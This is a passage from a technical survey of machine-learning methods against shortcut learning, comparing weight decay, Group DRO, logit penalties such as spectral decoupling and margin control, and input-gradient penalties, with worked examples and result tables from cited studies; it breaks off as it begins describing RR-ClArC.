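It is difficult to know which feature to penalise. Kumar and colleagues prove that their penalty needs only the correct ranking of the features' effects, not their correct sizes. Their proof covers a simplified case, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes on a representation that already separates causes from shortcuts. For least squares, a correct ranking is not enough. Suppose an estimator assigns an effect of 0.6 to U and 0.5 to S, which is the correct order. At λ = 0.1, the causal-effect penalty then gives U a weight of 0.66 and S a weight of 0.25,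 so the model relies on the shortcut slightly more than under plain L2. The estimated effects must be far apart, which is hardest to achieve when the features are strongly correlated.

### Standardising the features does not rescue L1

Hong and colleagues also derive conditions under which each penalty removes a shortcut completely. They consider one known concept C, one unknown concept U and a shortcut S = δc·C + δu·U. When δc is positive, their condition for L1 is δc + δu ≤ 1. They claim that standardising every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 makes this sum exactly 1, so L1 would always succeed on standardised data.

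The claim confuses adding coefficients with adding variances. If C and U have variance 1 and correlation r, then S has variance 1 only when

δc² + δu² + 2r·δc·δu = 1

which is the same as

(δc + δu)² = 1 + 2(1 − r)·δc·δu

The sum can equal 1 only if one of the coefficients is zero or C and U are perfectly correlated. If both coefficients are positive and their correlation r is below 1, the sum exceeds 1, so standardising makes the condition fail. For example, if C and U are independent and contribute equally, each coefficient is 0.71 and the sum is 1.41.

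L1 may still work in this small case, for a different reason. The derivation penalises the weight on C, although the paper's definition of L1 exempts known concepts. If the weight on C is not penalised, the condition for positive coefficients becomes δu ≤ 1, and standardising ensures this as long as C and U are not negatively correlated. But this argument depends on there being only one unknown concept. With two, a standardised shortcut can combine both and incur a smaller penalty than using them separately, as in the L1 example above.

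### Colored MNIST, MultiNLI and MIMIC

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets with more realistic inputs, running each experiment ten times. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label on every training image, and this relationship is reversed in the test set. Increasing the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Since it cannot exceed 1, the model went from ranking almost every pair wrongly to ranking almost all of them correctly.

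This is a large gain, but the set-up made it easier. The known concepts came from the last layer of a network trained on a separate set of digits with random colours, so they already gave a good answer that did not depend on colour. A developer with such a dataset could train on it directly. The gain is also not clear evidence that the penalties removed the shortcut. L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights on unknown concepts close to zero but left a wide spread of weights on the shortcut features, which Hong and colleagues interpret as continued reliance. They suggest the known concepts were informative enough for the model to get the digits right anyway.

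The task used sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset and was to say whether the first sentence entails or contradicts the second. The researchers selected training pairs in which negation words went with contradiction, and test pairs in which negation words went with entailment. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse. In this dataset, the shortcut features correlated with both the known and the unknown concepts, and the known concepts alone were probably not enough to do the task.

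The third dataset came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and was used to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. The researchers generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay itself and made them random in the test set. These shortcuts were highly correlated with the outcome and hard to remove with the penalties. The division into known and unknown concepts was also weaker here. The researchers counted a variable as known if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1, which gave them 12 known and 7 unknown concepts. Shortcuts also correlate with the outcome, so this rule could not protect a developer who did not already know which variables were shortcuts.

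The penalties mostly shrank the weights on unknown concepts. The weights on known concepts usually survived or grew, although EYE shrank them towards zero on Colored MNIST. In the synthetic test with a shortcut built from unknown concepts, L1 and EYE pushed the weights on the real causes to near zero. Very weak penalties left the shortcut in place, and very strong ones removed both the shortcut and the model's ability to predict. On Colored MNIST, a wide range of strengths between these extremes was useful, but on MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also reduced accuracy.

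### From linear models to neural networks

In a neural network, unlike in a linear model, a feature's weight doesn't directly measure how much the model relies on it, because later layers can amplify or cancel what the first layer does. Hong and colleagues trained a network with ten units in its first layer on the synthetic data and applied the penalties to that layer's weights. The penalties failed even when the shortcut came only from known concepts, although all of them had worked in that case for a linear model. The researchers suggest that depth weakens the penalties, and they recommend simpler models.

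A weight penalty can fall without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. One way is through rescaling, a loophole that Arjovsky and colleagues found when designing their own penalty. If an L2 penalty covers only the first layer of a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, training can shrink that layer's weights and biases and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate.

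Penalising every layer closes that loophole, but it still favours whichever solution needs the smallest weights. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that this is usually the core solution. They say a shortcut concentrates its signal in a few large weights, so weight decay gradually moves the network away from it. But the worked examples above show that the shortcut can need smaller weights than the core solution. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its definitions assume larger weights for the shortcut and a later remark assumes smaller ones.

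An experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also does not support the view that weight decay removes the shortcut. Coloured borders were added to the photographs so that the colour matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. If decay had made the network rely on objects instead of borders, accuracy should have been highest with intermediate decay, but it fell as decay got stronger.

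### Ordinary tuning selects a penalty that increases reliance

A developer usually picks λ by testing several values on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* why this is risky for L2. They study inputs made of a core part and a shortcut part, such as a boat and its blue background, where the label depends only on the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and calculate how strongly the model's output varies with the original label.

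Averaged over the label noise, linear regression without a penalty does not rely on the shortcut, provided that the data determine a unique solution. With an L2 penalty, reliance first rises with the penalty strength λ, then returns to zero as the penalty suppresses the model's whole output. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this pattern, which also appears in the two-feature example, holds for data with many dimensions.

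They also prove that the λ with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. The proof assumes that the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and that there are enough examples relative to the number of features. A moderate penalty lowers error on ordinary test data because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the training labels. The shortcut can also help there because it still carries information about the core feature. Neither effect protects the model when the background changes. A developer who tunes λ in the usual way therefore gets a model that relies on the shortcut more than the unpenalised one did.

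Removing the penalty does not stop large networks from relying on the shortcut. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a wide two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, reliance remained substantial even with the penalty's strength, λ, close to zero. They explain this with a simpler model that has a fixed random first layer and trains only the last one. If that model is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an extra L2 penalty, even when the developer sets λ to zero. The size of this extra penalty depends partly on how nonlinear the function applied by each unit is. In one experiment, the extra penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, an S-shaped function, and the model relied on the shortcut. For a nearly linear function, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

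### Weight decay works better on rare shortcuts

An L2 penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut that appears in only a few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) planted patterns such as a small square or a patch of random noise in a few training images of one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for datasets with ten classes).

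Networks learned the most conspicuous noise pattern from just one to three planted images among 50,000 or more. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Natural contexts such as autumn scenes had a similar effect. In five of nine trials, ten training images that linked a context to one class significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that context to that class.

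On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a suitable amount of weight decay reduced reliance on a planted pattern and improved accuracy on images that contained it, with little loss on normal images. Adding random noise to the inputs also helped. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not help without lowering accuracy. None of these methods completely prevented the networks from learning the pattern.

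At least in a linear model, L2 shrinks rare patterns more because it multiplies the weight along a direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance along that direction and λ is the penalty strength. A pattern that takes the value 1 in 10 of 60,000 images and 0 elsewhere has a variance of about 0.00017. At λ = 0.01, L2 reduces its weight to less than 2% of its unpenalized size. A common shortcut, such as the water behind most waterbirds, varies a great deal across the training set, so L2 barely shrinks its weight. L2 instead reduces the model's ability to tell the bird from the water, because the two usually appear together.

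### Strong weight decay can help a different training objective

In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, strong weight decay made models trained in the ordinary way perform much worse on waterbirds photographed over land. The same penalty helped when they changed the task loss using group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group the model currently handles worst instead of the average loss. Group DRO requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

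The experiments also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The strong penalty had a λ of 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds.

| Training | Weight decay | Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy | CelebA, worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Default | 60.0% | 41.1% |
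| Ordinary | Strong | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | Default | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With default weight decay, the networks memorised nearly every training image. If the loss is close to zero on every image, the average loss and the worst-group loss are also close to zero, so the same models satisfy both objectives. On CelebA, minimising either loss with this weight decay gave the same worst-group accuracy on the test set.

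Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training image, and the training objective then determines which errors remain. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training images was 97.5% with Group DRO and 35.7% with ordinary training. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so high accuracy on rare training images carried over to new ones.

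Stopping training early had a similar effect. With early stopping, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 6.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help the language model BERT, but early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. The benefit came from specifying which groups to protect while preventing a perfect fit to the training data, and an L2 penalty was only one way to prevent that fit.

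Because weight decay can have such large effects, it can also distort tests of other penalties. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* examines methods that use masks, which mark the parts of an image that a model should ignore. In experiments that varied the share of images with masks, the researchers had also changed weight decay in proportion to that share. When they varied the two separately on DecoyDERM, a dataset with planted decoys, the accuracy of four methods depended on weight decay and not on the share of images with masks.

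## Do penalties on the size of the outputs make a model learn the harder feature?

A penalty can also apply to a network's logit, the raw output that a formula converts into a probability. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, multiplying the logit f by the correct label y gives the margin, yf. A positive margin means a correct answer, and the larger it is, the more confident the answer. The probability p of the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−yf)).

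A developer can penalize the size of a model's logits without knowing what the shortcut is, but this can't directly steer the model away from the shortcut. The penalty can help only if the core feature is learnable and the shortcut is just easier to extract, so that limiting the model's confidence makes it learn the core feature too.

### How an easy feature starves a harder one

Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to an example's margin has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Suppose the background agrees with the label on 95 of 100 bird photographs, and a network has learned only the background, with margins of 5 on those images and −5 on the other five. The gradient sizes for the 95 images added up to 47.5 at the start of training, when every margin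 was 0, and now add up to 0.6.

*Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two weakly coupled features differ in strength and the network is so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights.

In the bird example, however, the five exceptions have a combined push of almost 5, about eight times that of the other 95 images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar contrast for the start of training, when examples that fit the shortcut always slow down but the exceptions can speed up if the shortcut is strong enough. Starvation therefore explains why the network stops learning about birds from the common images, but not why it fails to learn about them from the exceptions.

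### Spectral decoupling

The remedy in *Gradient Starvation* is spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on squared weights with one on squared logits:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (sum of squared logits)

In theory, when an image's loss is still high, training can reduce it by relying more on a feature the network already uses, such as the background, or by learning a new one, such as the bird. Relying more on the background also raises the logits of many images that the network already classifies confidently, which increases the penalty. Learning to recognize the bird avoids some of that increase.

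The mathematics tracks each example's force, α = 1 − p. Under weight decay, the equation for one example's α contains the α of every other example that shares features with it, weighted by the strength of those features. When the penalty acts on the logits instead, the feature strengths cancel, and each α changes in proportion to

log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ

No other example appears in this expression, which is why the method's name refers to decoupling. The logarithm is the example's margin, so training converges when the margin equals α/λ. At λ = 0.1, that margin is about 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of 84%. Above it, the penalty lowers the margin more than cross-entropy raises it.

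Every training example therefore ends at the same margin, but the equation does not determine which feature produces it. A network could output 1.63 × bird, with the bird feature equal to +1 or −1, or it could output 1.63 × background and memorise a correction of 3.26 for each exception. Both solutions give a margin of 1.63 on every training image, so they have the same task loss and penalty. The derivation assumes a network flexible enough to produce any set of logits on the training data, and such a network can also memorise exceptions.

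### The network still learns the colour

In the test environment of Colored MNIST, colour usually points to the wrong label. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy there from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of networks trained on grey images. Invariant risk minimisation, which needs each training image to be labelled with the environment it came from, scored 67.1%.

The researchers then tested the trained networks on blank images that contained only the misleading colour. The ordinary network and the one with the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both still followed the colour when it was the only cue. The penalty made the network less confident in these predictions, raising their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.00 to 0.41. When a digit was also present, it usually outweighed the colour. The penalty therefore improved performance, but the network still used the colour, just as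 the classifier that computes 4 × bird + 1 × background still uses the background.

The penalty alone cannot account for this result. When colour and digit disagree in the training data, colour is right more often. The penalty treats positive and negative logits alike, so it shrinks the best logit for such an image but never changes its sign. A network that minimised the penalised loss over all such data would still follow the colour, whatever the value of λ. The successful network must not have reached that minimum, so the training settings matter. The researchers switched the penalty on at step 450 and tuned their settings on the test environment, as they did for the other methods. They note that ordinary overfitting also began at step 450, so a developer might find that step without test data.

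On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls logits towards a target γ instead of zero, with separate values of λ and γ for each hair colour. The researchers chose these four values to maximise worst-group performance. Since blond hair is the rarer label and blond men are the rarest group, some of the gain may come from correcting the label imbalance rather than from weaker reliance on gender.

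### Why a perfect core feature can still lose

On Waterbirds, unlike on Colored MNIST, a model could reach zero training loss using only the core feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why ordinary training still produces a model that depends on the shortcut.

The experiment uses a linear model with three kinds of input. The core feature always equals the label. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times larger, and the remaining inputs are random noise. With 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the model reached 100% training accuracy. On data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

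The explanation lies in which perfect solution the training procedure approaches. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest squared weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut can make those weights smaller. Take 1,000 examples with ten exceptions and 900 noise inputs:

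- **Core feature alone:** a weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1. The squared weight is 1.
- **Shortcut and noise:** a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the 990 ordinary examples a margin of 1, with a squared weight of 0.01. Each exception now has a margin of −1 and needs another 2. Its own noise pattern can supply this with squared weights of about 4/900, or 0.044 for all ten. The total is about 0.054.

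Overlaps between the noise patterns raise the second total, but it stays well below 1. The exceptions therefore strongly affect the weights, as in the bird example, but the model can fit the exceptions by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples.

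Weight decay favours the same small weights. In a version of the task with 800 inputs, a very weak L2 penalty on the weights raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy below what the model reached with no penalty.

### Making the margins equal

Puli and colleagues propose training the model to give every example the same margin. In their linear task, the core feature contributes a to every example's margin, while the shortcut adds s for ordinary examples and subtracts s for exceptions. Without noise, the margins are a + s and a − s, which are equal only if s is zero. Noise could close the gap for a few examples, but with fewer weights than examples it cannot do so exactly for all of them. The researchers prove that any linear model with uniform margins must therefore use only the core feature.

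They call their losses margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows up to a certain point, then rises again:

- **σ-damp** multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies cross-entropy to the result.
- **σ-stitch** follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u, then treats a larger margin m as if it were 2u − m.
- **The log penalty** adds λ log(1 + f²) to cross-entropy.
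- **Spectral decoupling** adds λf², which differs from the earlier formula only in the scale of λ.

Spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy on the linear task. Equal margins explain this success. The starvation theorem does not, because it assumes that different training examples are nearly orthogonal, and many examples in this task share a large shortcut. The decoupling equation also predicts equal margins, so the two accounts give the same effect of the penalty on the logits but different reasons why the model relied on the shortcut.

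The guarantee doesn't extend to large networks. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a model with more weights than examples has many uniform-margin solutions, including ones that use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. When they trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples of the same artificial data, it still reached 100% test accuracy with the margin-control losses, but stayed below 40% with ordinary training.

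### Results on photographs and online comments

Puli and colleagues next fine-tuned ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. They compared margin control with Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then gives the examples it misclassified extra weight when training a second.

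The first figure in each cell below is worst-group test accuracy when the researchers tuned with group labels. The second is the same measure when they tuned with class labels alone. All figures are averages of two runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
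| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training in every column, and the advantage mostly remained without group labels. But on CelebA, spectral decoupling tuned with group labels gained only 8.6 points, compared with 43 in *Gradient Starvation*. The gain was smaller mainly because the ordinary baseline was much better. Tuning the baseline's learning rate and weight decay changed its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The baseline's two runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

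Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay have a similar effect to margin control because they keep margins from growing. Their best ordinary model on CelebA came from the 13th pass through the data, when its loss was about 0.4 both on images that fitted the shortcut and on the exceptions. Margin control was less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay. It exceeded 70% for all eight combinations tested, while ordinary training exceeded 60% for only two.

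Label imbalance also complicates these results. In all three datasets, more than 75% of examples have the same label, and the researchers gave the margin-control losses separate settings for each class but made no such adjustment to the ordinary baseline. A fairer control would rebalance the classes without using any information about the shortcut. CelebA also contains labelling errors. Even a σ-damp model trained on equal numbers from each group, which removes the shortcut from the data, reached only 89% on its worst group. The best penalties came within about six points of that.

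### When the harder feature stays unlearned

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods, using the same tuning procedure for all of them and the same network within each dataset. They report unbiased accuracy, which weights every group equally. Spectral decoupling raised it from 80.3% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 44.8% to 46.9% on a visual question answering test. Each result comes from a single run.

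Spectral decoupling, which penalises the size of the outputs, did not help on Biased MNIST. Each image in this dataset shows a digit in a grid with seven shortcuts, including the digit's colour, its position and the background texture. Each shortcut agrees with the digit 70% of the time in training. Ordinary training scored 42.0% and spectral decoupling 41.3%, averaged over three runs. Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model, scored 56.6% with the same network, so the network could learn more about the digits than it did with the output penalty.

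*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) is a cleaner test. Each image is a collage of four blocks, one showing a handwritten digit and the others showing pictures from harder datasets. In training, all four blocks indicate the label. Ordinary networks relied on the digit, scoring 99.7% when tested on that block and 50.0% to 51.2% on the others, where chance is 50%. With spectral decoupling, they scored 99.1% on the digit and 49.8% to 50.7% on the others, even though the researchers reported the best of 32 models for each block.

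The penalty fails here because, when the digit gives the right answer on every training image, a network can give all the images the same margin using the digit alone and has no reason to learn anything else. This result counts against the idea that capping confidence lets a network learn the features the shortcut had suppressed, since that idea predicts an improvement here. Output penalties seem to need some training images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, though nobody has to label which images those are.

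### Lower confidence with the same decisions

The easiest way to lower the penalty is to shrink every logit. Suppose a model follows the background completely, with a logit of 5 over water and −5 over land. Dividing its logits by 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any answer. Swapping the background now changes the predicted probability by 24 percentage points instead of 99, so reliance measured in probabilities falls sharply even though the model still follows the background completely. Experiments on output penalties therefore also need to count how many answers change when the background is swapped.

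*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network's decisions when a penalty controls its margins. When the task loss is squared error, adding (λ/2)f² to ½(f − y)² changes the best linear solution from f to f/(1 + λ), so every logit shrinks by the same factor and every decision stays the same. Cross-entropy is also close to quadratic when margins are small, so a strong output penalty makes it behave much like squared error.

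Hidayat's results on digits with photographic backgrounds suggest that squared error can itself reduce reliance on shortcuts, but it does not remove the advantage of common examples. Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from zero, a cluster with a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(v + π), where v is the average variance within clusters. At v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. At v = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.980.

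This also shows why margin control works so well on Puli and colleagues' artificial data. Their core feature has the same value for every example of a class, so a linear model can give all examples the same margin. Real birds differ in pose, size and lighting. The more they differ, the less equal a simple model's margins are, and the more the common combinations of bird and background influence its decisions.

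## Do penalties on saliency maps and input gradients change what the model uses?

A penalty on the size of the outputs applies in the same way to every image, whatever the shortcut is. A developer who knows where the shortcut is in each image can instead penalise the input gradient there. But a network can have a small gradient at the pixels behind a bird and still rely on the background, because the gradient measures only the effect of a very small change to those pixels. A network relies on the background if its output changes when, for example, a forest replaces the water.

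### Marking part of the image as irrelevant

The method of Ross and colleagues requires a mask A for each image, equal to 1 at the pixels the developer considers irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. The penalty is

sum over all images and pixels of (A × slope)²

where the slope is how fast the sum of the log probabilities of all classes changes with that pixel. The researchers also considered demanding large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because these gradients should be small when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

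In the Decoy MNIST dataset, each handwritten digit has a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the shade of the square reveals the digit (it equals 255 − 25 × the digit), but in the test set the shade is random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on digits without squares, and it returned to that level when trained with a penalty on the input gradient inside the squares.

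They got a similar result with a table of tumour measurements to which they had added iris flower measurements. Removing the flower columns at test time lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. With a penalty on those columns, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy.

A third experiment shows that the choice of what to penalise can matter. It used tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and one on three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the gradient at the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, once about 1,000 images (5% of the data) had masks marking the corners. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

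### Why a zero gradient does not mean zero reliance

Suppose a shortcut is either absent (s = 0) or present (s = 1), like a hospital tag on an X-ray, and the model's output depends on it through

h(s) = 3s² − 2s³

Every training image has either no tag (s = 0) or a full tag (s = 1), and the slope, 6s(1 − s), is zero at both values. A gradient penalty would therefore be zero on every training image. Adding the tag still moves the output from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, because the slope is positive between s = 0 and s = 1, where it reaches 1.5.

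The model can only do this if its slope changes quickly enough. If the slope is zero at both ends and cannot change by more than M per unit of s, the slope can reach at most M/2, at the midpoint, and the output can change by at most M/4. In the example M is 6, so the limit is 1.5 and a change of 1 is possible. If M were 0.4, switching the shortcut could change the output by at most 0.1. A gradient penalty therefore limits reliance only when something else limits how quickly the slope can change.

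In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in a plane and treated the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. With a gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, so a small vertical step there did not change the predicted class. Between the points, however, the boundary curved, and a larger step could change the prediction. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary.

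They also derive a lower bound on the remaining reliance for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness the user can set directly. The bound shrinks only as the model becomes smoother. In a neural network, a weight penalty smooths the response to every feature, including the core feature, so using one to reduce the remaining reliance may also reduce accuracy. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* found that the accuracy of four mask-based methods on DecoyDERM depended on weight decay, and the need for smoothness may help explain why.

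Networks do not always end up using this loophole. In Decoy MNIST, the network recovered its full accuracy when the shades of the squares became random, which it could hardly have done if it still relied heavily on them. The loophole was available in principle, because the squares have only ten shades in training and a network's response could be flat at each shade and steep in between.

### A confident model can have a small gradient

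The size of the gradient also depends on which quantity the developer differentiates. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) penalises the gradient of the classification loss rather than of the log probabilities. The penalty sums the squares of this gradient outside the core region, the part of the image that shows the object.

With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the logit multiplied by 1 − p, the same factor that causes gradient starvation, so it nearly vanishes once the model is confident and right. Consider a model that uses only a shortcut s, equal to +1 or −1, and outputs the logit k × s. If the shortcut matches the label on every training image, increasing k from 1 to 5 has these effects:

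| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability when the shortcut flips | 46 points | 99 points |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 24.3 |

The penalty on the loss gradient falls by a factor of about 65 while reliance doubles, so the penalty and the task loss both push the model toward greater reliance. Images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer would counteract this, because the model's loss and gradient are both high on them. The formula used by Ross and colleagues avoids this problem. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* that common gradient penalties have another problem, because penalising the gradient for one class can leave the model sensitive to unreliable features of other classes.

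Singla and colleagues tested their penalty on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. To find the core regions, the parts of each image that show the object, they took 5,000 pairs of a class and a visual feature from a separate network. This network had been trained to withstand small changes to its input that were designed to fool it. Crowd workers judged whether each feature belonged to the object or to its surroundings, and the separate network's activation maps located the features in each image. The researchers then trained ResNet50 and measured its accuracy on images with random noise added everywhere outside the core region.

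This accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training and 54.4% with the saliency penalty. The difference is small, given a standard deviation of nearly two points across the four training runs. A second measure, which compares the damage from noise in the surroundings with the damage from noise on the object, barely changed (0.624 and 0.633). Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.1%.

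Training on images with noisy backgrounds raised accuracy on noisy images to 59.2%, and adding the penalty raised it further, to 63.9%. The test favours noise training because it uses the same kind of noise. Even so, the penalty added more in combination with noise than alone. Noise is a poor substitute for a misleading background, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if a bird appeared in the wrong habitat.

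### Changing the marked region instead of penalising its gradient

Heo and colleagues use the same masks as Ross and colleagues but alter the pixels inside them and train the model to give the same answer. The simplest version adds random noise. A second, PGD-Ex, searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. A third, IBP-Ex, calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every alteration up to a given size, then trains the model to be right even in the worst case within that range. IBP-Ex works only for small networks.

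In a linear model with squared error, adding noise to the masked features is the same as penalising the gradient. Noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of those features' squared weights to the expected loss, and the weights are the gradient. The two approaches differ only when the response is curved. In the example above, moving s from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by 0.028, while moving it to 1 changes the output by 1. Altering the shortcut therefore exposes reliance that a gradient penalty misses, provided that the alteration is large enough to change it from one value to another.

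Alterations become less effective when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D masked features that all equal the label, plus one core feature that equals the label with noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise gives the masked features a combined weight of D/(D + K). If K = 10, 10 masked features get half of the total weight, and 390 get 97.5%. An image of a handwritten digit has about twice that many pixels. Stronger noise reduces the masked features' share, but each extra copy of the shortcut helps the model average out the noise.

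Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original. A coloured block fills half the image and can appear on either side of the digit. It reveals the label in training but points to a wrong label at test time. They also used photographs of diseased plants, where the background is the shortcut, and the ISIC collection of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside harmless ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

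| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty beat ordinary training on all three datasets, which is evidence in its favour. On Decoy MNIST, average accuracy over the ten digits rose from 15.1% to 72.5%, a gain that cannot come merely from noisier answers. However, the researchers tuned their methods on images with misleading blocks, and a developer might not have such images.

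The gain on skin lesions is less clear. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on harmless lesions rose from 55.9% to 67.1% for those without a patch and from 96.5% to 99.0% for those with one. But accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The same pattern would appear if the model had only become more likely to answer "harmless".

Measurements on Decoy MNIST show how a gradient penalty can fall further than the shortcut's influence does. The typical gradient in the coloured block was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. But the ratio of that gradient to the gradient on the digit was higher with the penalty (0.26) than with IBP-Ex (0.05), because the penalty had shrunk the gradient almost everywhere, including on the digit. IBP-Ex kept the network responsive to the digit but did not fully suppress its response to the block. Combining the two methods made both the block's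 gradient and the ratio small, and average accuracy rose to 96.9%.

More recent work also alters image regions, sometimes without human masks. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* describes a method that searches each image for regions whose removal moves the prediction towards another class, fills them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains the model to still give the original label. With CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, accuracy reportedly rose by 5.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of the same objects. These gains don't establish that the model relies less on shortcuts in particular, because the method aims to stop it from depending on any single cue, whether that is a swan's neck or the water around it.

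### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

A mask is no help when the shortcut is spread over the whole image, as with a brighter X-ray. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, propose RR-ClArC, which represents the shortcut as a direction in one of the network's hidden layers. It works in four steps:

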